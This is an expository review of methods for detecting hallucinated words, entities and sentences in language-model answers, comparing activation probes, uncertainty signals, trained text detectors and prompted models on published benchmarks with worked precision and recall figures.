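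A probe that scores how likely each word is to be false must combine those scores to mark a whole claim. Averaging them can hide an error, because most words in a claim carry little information about whether it is true. Suppose the year is wrong in "In 1848 she published her notes", and the probe gives "1848" a score of 0.9 and the other five words 0.1 each. The average is 0.23. A true claim whose words all score 0.25 has a higher average, so the probe would rate it more likely to be false. Taking the highest word score instead gives 0.9 for the false claim and 0.25 for the true one.

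*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found in a pilot experiment that signals from a model's internal state were no better than guessing at predicting whether claims were correct. The experiment used LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. The paper suggests that unimportant words may have obscured the useful ones. It also notes that different wordings of the same claim produce different levels of confidence, so rewording a claim can change its score as well as lose its place in the text.

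The experiment didn't train a probe on its signals, so it doesn't rule out claim-level probes. Obeso and colleagues also used LongFact prompts, but scored each entity by its highest-scoring token. With that scoring, even untrained signals based on word probabilities reached AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76. The models and labels differed, so scoring entities instead of claims may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits the idea that averaging over a claim hides the signal.

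Scoring a unit by its highest token score causes more false alarms in longer units. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of one another, it will flag about 5% of correct five-token entities, 22% of correct 25-token sentences and 70% of correct 120-token answers. In practice, neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the increase smaller, but a threshold that works for names will still be too low for sentences.

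### From a word to a sentence

Marking the whole sentence avoids several of these problems. The reader can see who is supposed to have done what. The exact edges of the error no longer matter, and an alarm that comes a few words late may still fall in the right sentence. An overstatement or a missing warning can be marked even when no single word is wrong. Sentences may also be easier for models to judge. When Obeso and colleagues asked models to check their own answers, whole sentences worked better than short spans.

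Sentence marks don't show the reader which parts of a sentence are true and which are false. Obeso and colleagues had to drop sentences that mixed supported and unsupported entities from that test because neither label fitted them, but a tool in use can't drop them. In the Lovelace reply, precise marks would cover "1848" and "married Babbage", three words out of 39. Sentence marks would cover 26 words and seven of the ten claims, including five true ones. The reader would save little work, and might correct the year and move on without noticing that the marriage was also false.

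Marking whole sentences causes less unnecessary checking when errors are rare. Suppose an answer makes 300 claims, three to a sentence, and one claim in fifty is false. If the errors are scattered at random, perfect sentence marks would leave the reader about 18 claims to check, compared with six for perfect claim marks.

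## How does an activation probe score each token, and how accurate is it?

A probe's accuracy depends largely on its training data, which must label the false tokens in each answer. Obeso and colleagues built such a dataset for long factual answers and used it to train probes on five open models. CH-Wang and colleagues had trained similar probes in 2023, but those checked whether text was faithful to a supplied document rather than whether it was true.

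### Making and labelling the answers

Obeso and colleagues started with the 2,280 questions in LongFact. Models often answered these vaguely, so the team made LongFact++, a set about ten times larger. Most of its questions cover narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Others ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts of landmark US court cases. The team used only famous cases because models often refused to answer questions about obscure ones.

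Each prompt ended with a request for as many names, numbers, dates and other details as possible, so the answers are denser in checkable facts than most chatbot answers and probably contain more errors.

Claude Sonnet 4 then read each answer, picked out the entities, searched the web for each one, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two both count as false. The model sometimes made up entities. In one case it flagged the size of an investment in Facebook that the answer had never mentioned. A program therefore discarded any entity that didn't appear word for word in the answer.

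To check the labels, a person searched for evidence on 50 entities without seeing how they had been labelled, and reached the same verdict on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. For a larger test, the team had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them. The labelling model caught 729 of these (80.6%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed the other 175 errors because it hadn't picked them out for checking, and it never judged a planted error to be true.

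A false flag rate of 15.8% does more damage than it seems to, because most entities are true. Suppose a set of answers contains 200 false entities and 800 true ones. At the rates above, the labelling model would label 161 of the false ones and 126 of the true ones as false, so 44% of its "false" labels would be wrong. (Overall, 87% of its labels would be right, which fits the 84% agreement with the human checker.)

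The wrong labels may also follow a pattern. The instructions told the labelling model to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" if it couldn't confirm them. A probe trained on these labels may learn to flag obscure details as well as false ones, and a test that uses the same kind of labels wouldn't reveal this. When the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the test answers, the probes' AUC rose by about 0.01, so the choice between these two labelling models matters little. However, both models may make the same mistakes.

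### From activations to a score

The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at that token in one layer of the model, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means to multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns the total into a score, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. Obeso and colleagues take the activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the network.

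Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the scores disagree with the labels. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is −ln p for a token labelled false and −ln(1 − p) for one labelled true.

This loss penalizes sensible scores when the label covers more than the error. In the Lovelace reply, the label marks both tokens of "1848", "184" and "8", as false, although the correct year, 1843, also starts with "184". Sensible scores of 0.1 for "184" and 0.9 for "8" give losses of 2.30 and 0.11. Training would then raise the score of "184", and the probe would start to flag correct dates too.

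The remedy is a second term that looks only at the highest score in each entity. For "1848", that term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, so the low score on "184" costs nothing. If the entity is true, the highest score has to be low, which means that all of them do. The full loss combines the two:

L = (1 − ω) × Σ a × BCE(token label, p) + ω × Σ BCE(entity label, highest p in the entity)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all entities. The weight a is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others. Without this difference, the tokens outside entities would dominate because there are so many of them. Their low weight also limits the harm from errors that the labelling model missed, since these count as ordinary text.

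During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. If only the highest score counted from the start, the probe would learn from just one token per entity, and an untrained probe could give its highest score to any token in the entity. The first term lets the probe learn from every token until its scores are good enough for the second term to be useful.

By the end of training, words outside entities no longer affect the loss. The test results for long answers also count only the entities that the labelling model picked out, so the published accuracy figures don't show how often a probe would mark a word outside them.

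### Changing the model to suit the probe

A linear probe uses the model's activations without changing them. The second version of the probe also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's earlier layers. These weights change the activations so that false entities are easier to tell from true ones.

They can also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

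Total loss = (1 − λ) × L + λ × penalty

A higher λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. One version of the penalty is the adapted model's ordinary loss at predicting the next token. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities q(v) have moved from the original ones r(v). At each position, the divergence is Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) ÷ r(v)), summed over all possible tokens v. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

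The table shows the effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Version | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
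| Adapters, prediction penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Most of the published adapter results use the setting in the third row, which made this model noticeably worse at its main task. The KL penalty avoids this damage and lowers AUC by only 0.004. Obeso and colleagues recommend it for practical use.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

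Probes need thousands of labelled answers. A method that takes less work is to flag the places where the model's uncertainty about the next token was high, using probabilities it has already computed. One measure of this is −ln p(t), where p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. (Perplexity, a term also common in this field, is e raised to that number, so it ranks single tokens in the same order.) Another is entropy, −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v the model could have written.

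Suppose that after "In 184" the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "3", 0.3 to "8" and 0.1 to "2", and then writes "8". The first signal is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 and the entropy is 0.90, both fairly high, as they should be.

But these signals are also high when a model has several good ways to continue. After "Ada Lovelace was", it might write "born", "an" or "the", and each could lead to a true sentence. The signals don't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts, so they flag too many words.

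*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested both signals on HalluEntity, a dataset that divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, 15% of which are false. The units include ordinary words as well as names. With probabilities from Llama 3 8B, both signals had an AUC of 0.57. At the threshold with the best F1, token probability caught 74% of the false units, but its precision was only 18%, little better than the 15% expected from flagging units at random. In 1,000 units with 150 false, it would catch about 111 errors and raise about 506 false alarms.

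Part of the problem is that models become more confident as a sentence goes on, while errors become more common. Yeh and colleagues found that models were least sure of the first few words of a sentence, but only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six.

Looking only at names and other keywords helps, but not enough. Focus, a method that does this, also raises a word's score if the model drew on doubtful earlier words when writing it. It had an AUC of 0.78 and a precision of 38%. It still marked correct details such as "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale", because names tend to have low probabilities whether or not they are right. Larger models barely improved the results in most cases.

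These figures probably understate how well the signals work, since the probabilities came from models that hadn't written the text. The higher AUCs that Obeso and colleagues got on LongFact came from the writing model's own probabilities.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. To score an entity, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before it, have the model write ten new continuations, and use GPT-4.1 to group those that mean the same thing. The score is −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. If seven continuations date Lovelace's notes to 1843 and three to 1848, the score is 0.61. If all ten give the wrong date, 1848, the score is 0, the same as if all ten were right, so the method misses errors that the model makes every time. It is also slow, since an answer with 65 entities needs 650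 continuations.

### How accurate are the probes?

The next table compares these signals with the probes on Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested. The last column shows the share of false items that the adapter probe catches at the threshold where it also flags 10% of true items.

| Test | Entropy (AUC) | Semantic entropy (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) | Probe with adapters (AUC) | Recall with adapters |
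|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, which is encouraging because none of the training questions came from HealthBench. But the labels came from the same procedure, so any tendency to flag obscure details would raise the probes' scores here too.

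TriviaQA is an easier test than it looks because Obeso and colleagues removed the borderline cases. They had the model answer each question five times and kept only the questions it always got right or always wrong. The MATH result is for whole solutions, not individual steps.

On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (AUC 0.94 versus 0.92), and semantic entropy narrowly beat it on MATH. The probes' advantage is largest in long answers, which also take the most work to label.

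Training a probe on trivia questions alone would save a lot of that work, but the probe would be less accurate on long answers. Obeso and colleagues found that, for linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUC on long answers than those trained on long answers, no matter how many examples they had. The loss was under 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones.

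### What 70% recall means for a reader

An AUC of 0.90 sounds high, and so does catching 70% of errors while flagging only 10% of true entities. But precision, as explained earlier, also depends on the share of entities that are false. If that share is π, the precision is

0.7π ÷ (0.7π + 0.1(1 − π))

With 1,000 entities, this gives:

| False entities | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Errors left in unmarked text |
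|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% | 60 of 780 (7.7%) |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% | 3 of 894 (0.3%) |

A reader who checks a mark finds an error about two times in three in the first row, just over one time in four in the second, and almost never in the third. The unmarked text becomes more reliable down the table, mainly because there were fewer errors to begin with.

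The first row is realistic for small models that are asked for a lot of detail. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) checked nearly five million entities in answers that Google's Gemma 3 12B gave to LongFact++ questions. The answers averaged 65 entities each. About 23% of the entities were unsupported, and another 12% couldn't be judged either way. A more accurate model, or one that isn't asked for every possible detail, would be closer to the second or third row. If 5% of the 65 entities were false, the reader would see about two correct marks and six wrong ones.

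A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. To get back to 64% precision with 50 false entities in 1,000, the probe would have to catch 70% of the false ones while flagging only about 2% of the true ones. The results for Llama-3.3-70B don't show how much recall the probe would lose with a threshold that strict.

Errors in the labels make these figures less certain. If some entities labelled false are really true, a probe that correctly leaves them unmarked is counted as missing them, so its real recall could be higher than 70%. If the probe has instead learned to repeat the labelling model's mistakes, its real precision is lower than the table shows.

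### Reading another model's text

If a model's activations are private, outsiders can still run its finished answer through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. This takes an extra pass through the text.

Obeso and colleagues used five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to test whether adapter probes also work on text written by other models. A probe's AUC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. The probes must therefore rely mostly on something other than the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Perhaps the activations of the model reading the text show whether a detail fits what it learned in training.

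Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, although they also had more adapter weights to train. All the probes did worse on text written by larger models, probably because a small model can't recognise some of the true facts that a large one writes. That is a bad sign for using an open model to check a much stronger closed one, though this test didn't include a gap that wide. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also studies detection across models, but it uses text from models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and 59% of the tokens in one of its test sets are false.

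### Asking the model, or stopping it

A model may be unable to report a hallucination even when its activations contain the information needed to detect it. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from a model's answer back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Fine-tuning the models for this task hardly helped.

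The two Llama models in that test date from 2024, and the larger one did much better, so current models may well be better judges of their own work. But Prasad and colleagues found that probes also outperformed the newer Gemma 3's own judgments on a related task. The model wrote up to 256 possible corrections for each error, and the researchers chose the best one using either probes or the model's own ratings from 1 to 10. With all 256 to choose from, the corrections chosen using probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

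A probe that runs while the model is writing can also stop an answer instead of marking it. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B answered 761 of every 1,000 questions (212 right, 549 wrong). With the probe, it answered 191 (96 right, 95 wrong). The probe therefore removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones.

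The team considers that loss too large for practical use. Highlighting does less harm because readers could still see the 116 correct answers, though they would be marked with a warning.

### Do more complicated probes work better?

A weighted sum can't represent combinations, such as one activation that matters only when another is high. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced it with a small neural network that can represent them. They trained both kinds of probe on Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, the AUC rose from 0.902 for the linear probe to 0.953 for the network. Recall at a 10% false positive rate rose much less, from 68.9% to 70.2%, so a reader using that threshold would hardly notice the difference.

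Results on the other tests were mixed. On HealthBench the linear probe had the higher AUC (0.965 to 0.955), but the network had the higher recall. The network's largest advantage was on TriviaQA, where its recall was 69% and the linear probe's was 17%. That gap may reflect this particular linear probe more than linear probes in general, since Obeso and colleagues reached 76% with a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B after including TriviaQA questions in its training. Liang and Wang scored individual tokens, not entities, so the two papers' results aren't strictly comparable. The accuracy column in Liang and Wang's table is also identical to the AUC column, presumably by mistake.

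Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that the extra complexity is mostly unnecessary. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ready-made true and false answers and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average for true answers from the average for false ones to get a single direction in activation space. Scoring answers only by their position along that direction gave an AUC of 0.834. When they removed the direction from the data, detection fell to chance (0.499).

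A weighted sum is well suited to separating true answers from false ones if they differ mainly in their averages. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights reached an AUC of 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more complicated designs. Liang and Wang found the opposite, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the different setting. Lee and colleagues limit their own conclusion to paired answers of this kind. They scored whole answers that other people or models had written, not tokens as a model produced them. The direction that separated true from false answers also differed between datasets, so a probe could not learn one general "false" direction and use it everywhere.

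The choice of layer may matter as much as the shape of the probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Obeso and colleagues' rule selects layer 30. Liang and Wang found that layer 22 worked best, while Lee and colleagues found that layer 14 did.

*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate detector that has done well on descriptions of images. It uses the activations for the answer, the question and parts of the image, along with the strength of the connections the model made between them. On a test of whether the objects mentioned are in the picture, its F1 was 63.1 out of 100, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier detector. A version that runs during writing makes the model choose again when a token scores too high. This cut mentions of absent objects by up to 55% and slowed writing by only 6%. For these descriptions, the detector can compare the words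 with the image, but for a date in a biography it can rely only on the model's memory.

Prasad and colleagues come closest to repeating the original experiment on a newer model. They use two small neural networks that take Gemma 3's activations as input. The first groups tokens into entities, and the second uses the whole entity to estimate how likely it is to be false. To create the labels, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro search for evidence on each entity twice, and they labeled any entity with conflicting verdicts "insufficient information".

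The second network had an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini supplied the entity boundaries. In use, the first network had to find the boundaries, and further training had changed Gemma. Under these conditions, the two networks together had a precision of 88% and a recall of 61% at a threshold of 0.7. These fell to 85% and 56% when the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it.

That setting is stricter than the 10% false positive rate above. If 23% of the entities were false, as in the training data, a precision of 88% and a recall of 61% would mean that the probe flagged only about 2.5% of the true entities. With the same recall and false positive rate, a set of answers with 50 false entities in 1,000 would get about 30 correct marks and 24 false alarms, and the probe would miss about 20 false entities.

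## How do detectors that read only the text find false spans?

A detector without access to activations has to compare the answer with a source such as a document the user supplies, pages it retrieves, or what its own model learned in training. Developers have mainly built such detectors by training an encoder to score every token, fine-tuning a generative model to write out the false text, or prompting a general-purpose model.

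### Scoring every token

An encoder is a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of writing one, so it can use the words on both sides of each token. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, fine-tuned an encoder called ModernBERT to find unsupported text. It works in four steps:

1. A program joins the source document, the question and the answer into one text of up to 4,096 tokens.
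2. The encoder reads all of it and gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported.
3. The program keeps the tokens with a probability above 0.5.
4. It merges neighbouring tokens into spans.

Suppose the source is a biography that names Lovelace's husband as William King. If the encoder gives "She" 0.2, "married" 0.7 and "Babbage" 0.9, the mark covers "married Babbage". If "married" gets 0.4 instead, the mark covers only "Babbage".

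The training data came from *RAGTruth*, the collection of answers mentioned earlier. To build it, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models write nearly 18,000 answers from supplied material. The models answered questions from web passages, summarised news, and described restaurants and bars from structured records. Two people marked the errors in each answer, along with details that might be true but weren't in the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. A mark from LettuceDetect is therefore a judgement about faithfulness, meaning that the source doesn't support the marked words.

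The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and checks 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. Its F1 was 0.79 for deciding whether an answer contained an error, but 0.59 for finding the characters that people had marked as errors. In summaries, it found 35% of those characters.

*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes an encoder that hides words in the answer and tries to predict them from the source alone, on the assumption that supported words are easier to predict. Each prediction draws on particular words in the source, so the detector can also show the reader which passage to compare with the answer.

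### Writing out the false text

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a generative model, Llama-2-13B, on the same data. The model reads the source and the answer and writes out the unsupported phrases, which a program then finds in the answer. Its F1 for spans was 0.53, slightly below that of LettuceDetect, which is about a thirtieth of its size.

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison of both kinds of detector, trained on a mix of documents, computer code and the output of software tools. The generative detector had a higher span F1 than the encoder, 0.69 against 0.64. But the generative model had about six times as many parameters and could read four times as much text at once, so the design may not explain the difference.

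*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) introduced FAVA, a system that finds its own evidence by retrieving five Wikipedia passages. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then rewrites the answer with tags around the errors. Each tag gives the type of error and, where possible, a correction. In the Lovelace reply, FAVA might tag "1848" as a wrong entity and insert "1843" next to it.

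To make the training data, Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia passages in other styles, such as a blog post or a tweet. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors of six types, including wrong entities, wrong relations and invented things. This gave about 35,000 examples in which the location of every inserted error was known. Newer models can learn more from such data. *FRED* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, did better on FAVA's data than OpenAI's o3.

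### Prompting a general model

The third design needs no training. In *SHAM-Bench*, an October 2026 comparison of detectors, Sicong Huang and Ian Lane gave a model the question, the evidence and the answer, and asked it to list the unsupported parts. They included a few worked examples in the prompt and asked for the shortest span that captured each error. For "The capital of France is Berlin", the correct output is "Berlin".

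Like the substring matching described earlier, this fails if the model doesn't copy a span exactly. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Rui Min, Tianyu Pang and colleagues found that only 64% of the passages that four models returned matched the original text. The rate was 96% for GPT-4.1 but 27% for a small open model. The team then had o4-mini look for the intended passage, in up to three rounds, which raised the average to 98%.

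Older prompted models also marked far too much text. On RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo found 61% of the unsupported characters, but only 18% of what it marked was unsupported.

Models find false spans more accurately when they reason before marking them. Huang and Lane found that reasoning raised the span F1 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.30 to 0.44, and that of GPT-5-mini from 0.43 to 0.50. Much of the gain for Qwen3-4B came from answers that contained no errors, where its average score rose from 0.13 to 0.67 because it marked less correct text as false.

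### When the evidence is missing

LettuceDetect and the RAGTruth detector learned to mark text as wrong if the source doesn't support it. Without a source, every factual statement is unsupported, so their marks can't separate true details from false ones. At best, the detectors could use patterns in their training data, such as which kinds of detail tend to be wrong.

An incomplete source causes a milder form of the same problem. Kovács and colleagues encountered this when checking computer code. An answer might correctly use a function defined in another file, but if the detector isn't given that file, the function's name looks invented. To address this, they added the missing definitions and documentation to the evidence.

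How well FAVA works depends on what its search finds. When Mishra and colleagues used it to correct biographies written by a small model, the share of supported facts rose from 42.5% to 44.2% with one retrieved passage and to 47.0% with five. It reached 50.1% when one of the five was the introduction to the person's own Wikipedia article. FAVA was weaker on invented things and unverifiable statements, partly because five passages can't show that something appears nowhere else.

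A prompted model can rely on its memory. Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT identify the sentences with errors in answers it had written. Its F1 was 0.50 from memory and 0.65 when it was given Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 scored 0.61 from memory, so using a stronger model made up for most of the missing evidence. However, a model working from memory is likely to miss a false claim if its memory contains the same mistake.

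### Comparing the designs

SHAM-Bench combines 6,461 human-marked answers from six existing datasets and covers six tasks. When a dataset had no evidence, Huang and Lane used GPT-5 to search for it, so the results for open questions and biographies also depend on that search.

The average span F1 over the six tasks was 0.518 for the RAGTruth detector, 0.498 for GPT-5-mini with reasoning, 0.482 for LettuceDetect and 0.381 for FAVA. The top three have similar averages but widely different scores on the individual test sets. Among the test sets in the table, FaithBench contains summaries by recent language models, and the Zhou sets contain summaries and translations from older systems. FAVABench contains real model errors that Mishra and colleagues' annotators marked.

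| Test set | RAGTruth detector | LettuceDetect | FAVA | Prompted GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth, descriptions from data | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Zhou, summaries | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Zhou, translations | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
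| FAVABench, open questions | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Mu-SHROOM, open questions | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| HalluEntity, biographies | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The RAGTruth detector averages 0.78 on the three RAGTruth sets, which resemble its training data, and 0.37 on the other six. LettuceDetect, trained on the same data, drops from 0.71 to 0.36. GPT-5-mini drops only from 0.56 to 0.46, and it beats each of the other two on five of the six unfamiliar sets. On Mu-SHROOM, its 0.64 is close to the 0.65 that Belikova and Rykov found when they scored one human annotator against the majority.

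Part of the drop comes from the scoring. SHAM-Bench calculates F1 for each answer and averages the results. Like SHROOM-Visions, it apparently gives a detector a perfect score for marking nothing in an error-free answer. About 70% of the question answers and summaries in RAGTruth contain no errors. If the test answers are similar, a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.7 on both sets, well above GPT-5-mini. Niu and colleagues instead pooled the characters from all answers, which removes this advantage. By their method, the RAGTruth detector's F1 on summaries was 0.39 rather than 0.84.

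FAVA's scores on the three RAGTruth sets are also close to what a blank detector would get (about 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3), so they may show little about how well FAVA finds errors.

But scoring doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini overtakes the trained detectors on unfamiliar sets, since they are all scored the same way there. Huang and Lane found that the RAGTruth detector marks about as much text as people had marked in its training data, even when the new answers contain many more errors. Marked spans cover about 3% of the words in the RAGTruth summaries and 47% in the Zhou summaries. PsiloQA, an encoder trained on answers that nearly all contained errors, instead marks too much.

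Prompted models don't always do better on unfamiliar material, though. When Kovács and colleagues tested detectors on code, the original LettuceDetect had a span F1 of 0.17, and the best of two large prompted models reached only 0.22. The prompted models often marked correct new code as unsupported because it wasn't in the existing files. The team's own generative detector scored much higher, at 0.60, although it had the advantage of training on code with errors planted in the same way as those in the test.

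### Scoring whole sentences

Detectors score higher when they only have to identify which sentences contain an error. GPT-5-mini's average F1 rises from 0.498 to 0.691, the highest of the seven detectors in the main comparison. LettuceDetect and the RAGTruth detector both score 0.638.

A detector can find the right sentence but mark mostly the wrong words. In one SHAM-Bench example, GPT-5-mini checked a one-sentence translation from a Chinese patent. The words it marked barely overlapped with the ones humans marked, giving a span F1 of 0.08, but its sentence F1 was 1 because the sentence did contain an error.

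High sentence scores are easy to get when most sentences are false. PsiloQA scored 0.91 on the Zhou summaries, 91% of which contain errors, by marking nearly every summary. GPT-5-mini scored 0.94 on Mu-SHROOM's short answers but 0.45 on FAVABench, where answers average 278 words and readers would need more help finding the errors.

### What the prompted detector missed

Huang and Lane also looked at which human marks GPT-5-mini had missed. Its marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans, or 74.9%. This measure is generous, because one shared word counts as an overlap, so a detector that marked every word would score 100%. The boundaries often differed a lot. GPT-5-mini's spans averaged 23 words longer than the human ones when it marked too much and 31 words shorter when it marked too little.

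They then had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, sort the other 2,524 spans by the reason for the miss. It attributed 64% to errors in the human labels. Most of the rest were subtle. Of all 2,524 spans, 14% overgeneralised from the source, 11% added an unsupported detail, 7% attached information to the wrong person or source, and 3% were subjective descriptions such as "cozy".

If GPT-5.4 was right about the labels, about 1,615 of the human marks were mistakes, and GPT-5-mini found 89% of the real errors. If only half of those 1,615 marks were mistakes, GPT-5-mini found 81%. Its measured recall depends heavily on GPT-5.4's judgments, which no expert checked.

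There are several reasons to doubt the 64%. The category was broad enough to include duplicate marks, fragments of longer marks, and statements that GPT-5.4 considered a "modest inference" from the source. An annotator following stricter rules could reasonably have marked some of those statements. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini come from the same company and may overlook the same errors, in which case the judge would tend to agree with the detector.

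The figure also covers only the spans that GPT-5-mini missed. A good detector will disagree with the human labels most often where those labels are wrong, so these spans probably contain more bad labels than the rest. Even if GPT-5.4 was right every time, the labeling mistakes it found make up only 16% of all the human marks.

Kovács and colleagues' review of their code test suggests more caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged doubtful labels, and a blind second review followed. The team then checked the 44 planted errors still in dispute against the original code and upheld the labels on 41, so nearly all of these challenges were wrong. Labels elsewhere may well be worse, because planted errors are more certain than ordinary human marks and the team was judging its own dataset. Experts could test GPT-5.4 in a similar way by judging a sample of the missed spans without seeing its verdicts.

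### Finding errors in reasoning

A solution to a mathematics problem can contain errors without contradicting any document. Min and colleagues built TokenHD, released in May 2026, to detect such errors. It reads only the problem and the solution, with no source document or correct answer, and scores each token of the solution. Its detectors are fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They are much faster than a prompted reasoning model because they don't write out any reasoning.

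The training labels came from other models. GPT-4o mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four "critic" models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, copied out the passages they considered wrong. Each critic did this several times, so its score for a token is the share of attempts in which it marked that token. The training label is a weighted average of these scores:

label = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

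Here a₁ to a₄ are the four critics' scores, and the weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. Min and colleagues chose the weights that brought the labels closest to those of stronger models on a small sample. The weights were about 0.6 for o4-mini, about 0.3 for GPT-4.1, and small for the other two.

Suppose o4-mini marks a token every time, GPT-4.1 marks it half the time, and the other models never do. The weighted label is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, while a simple average would be 0.375. With a threshold of 0.5, the token counts as false only under the weighted label. Weighting raised the labels' F1 from 0.60 to 0.78, measured against the stronger models' labels.

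Few tokens in a solution are false, so a detector could do well in training by giving every token a low score. To prevent this, the training also gives false tokens more weight. If 5% of the tokens are false, each false token counts 19 times as much as a correct one.

For the test, Min and colleagues combined labels from GPT-5 and o3. On faulty solutions to problems from MATH-500, a standard math benchmark, the largest TokenHD model had a token F1 of 0.65, up from 0.49 for the same Qwen3 model before training. GPT-4.1 scored 0.47 and o4-mini 0.71. The smallest TokenHD model scored 0.64, but it marked about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, while the largest marked about 1%. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, that is about 26 false marks instead of six.

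TokenHD did much worse on code and on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose errors it hadn't trained on. The table shows the token F1 of the largest model before and after the team added more varied training data, including code.

| Faulty solutions | Original training data | More varied training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.42 |
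| Code by GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.68 |

The new data helped a great deal with code on CodeElo, a set of programming problems, although the detector also wrongly marked more correct code. The data hardly helped with Gemini's mathematics.

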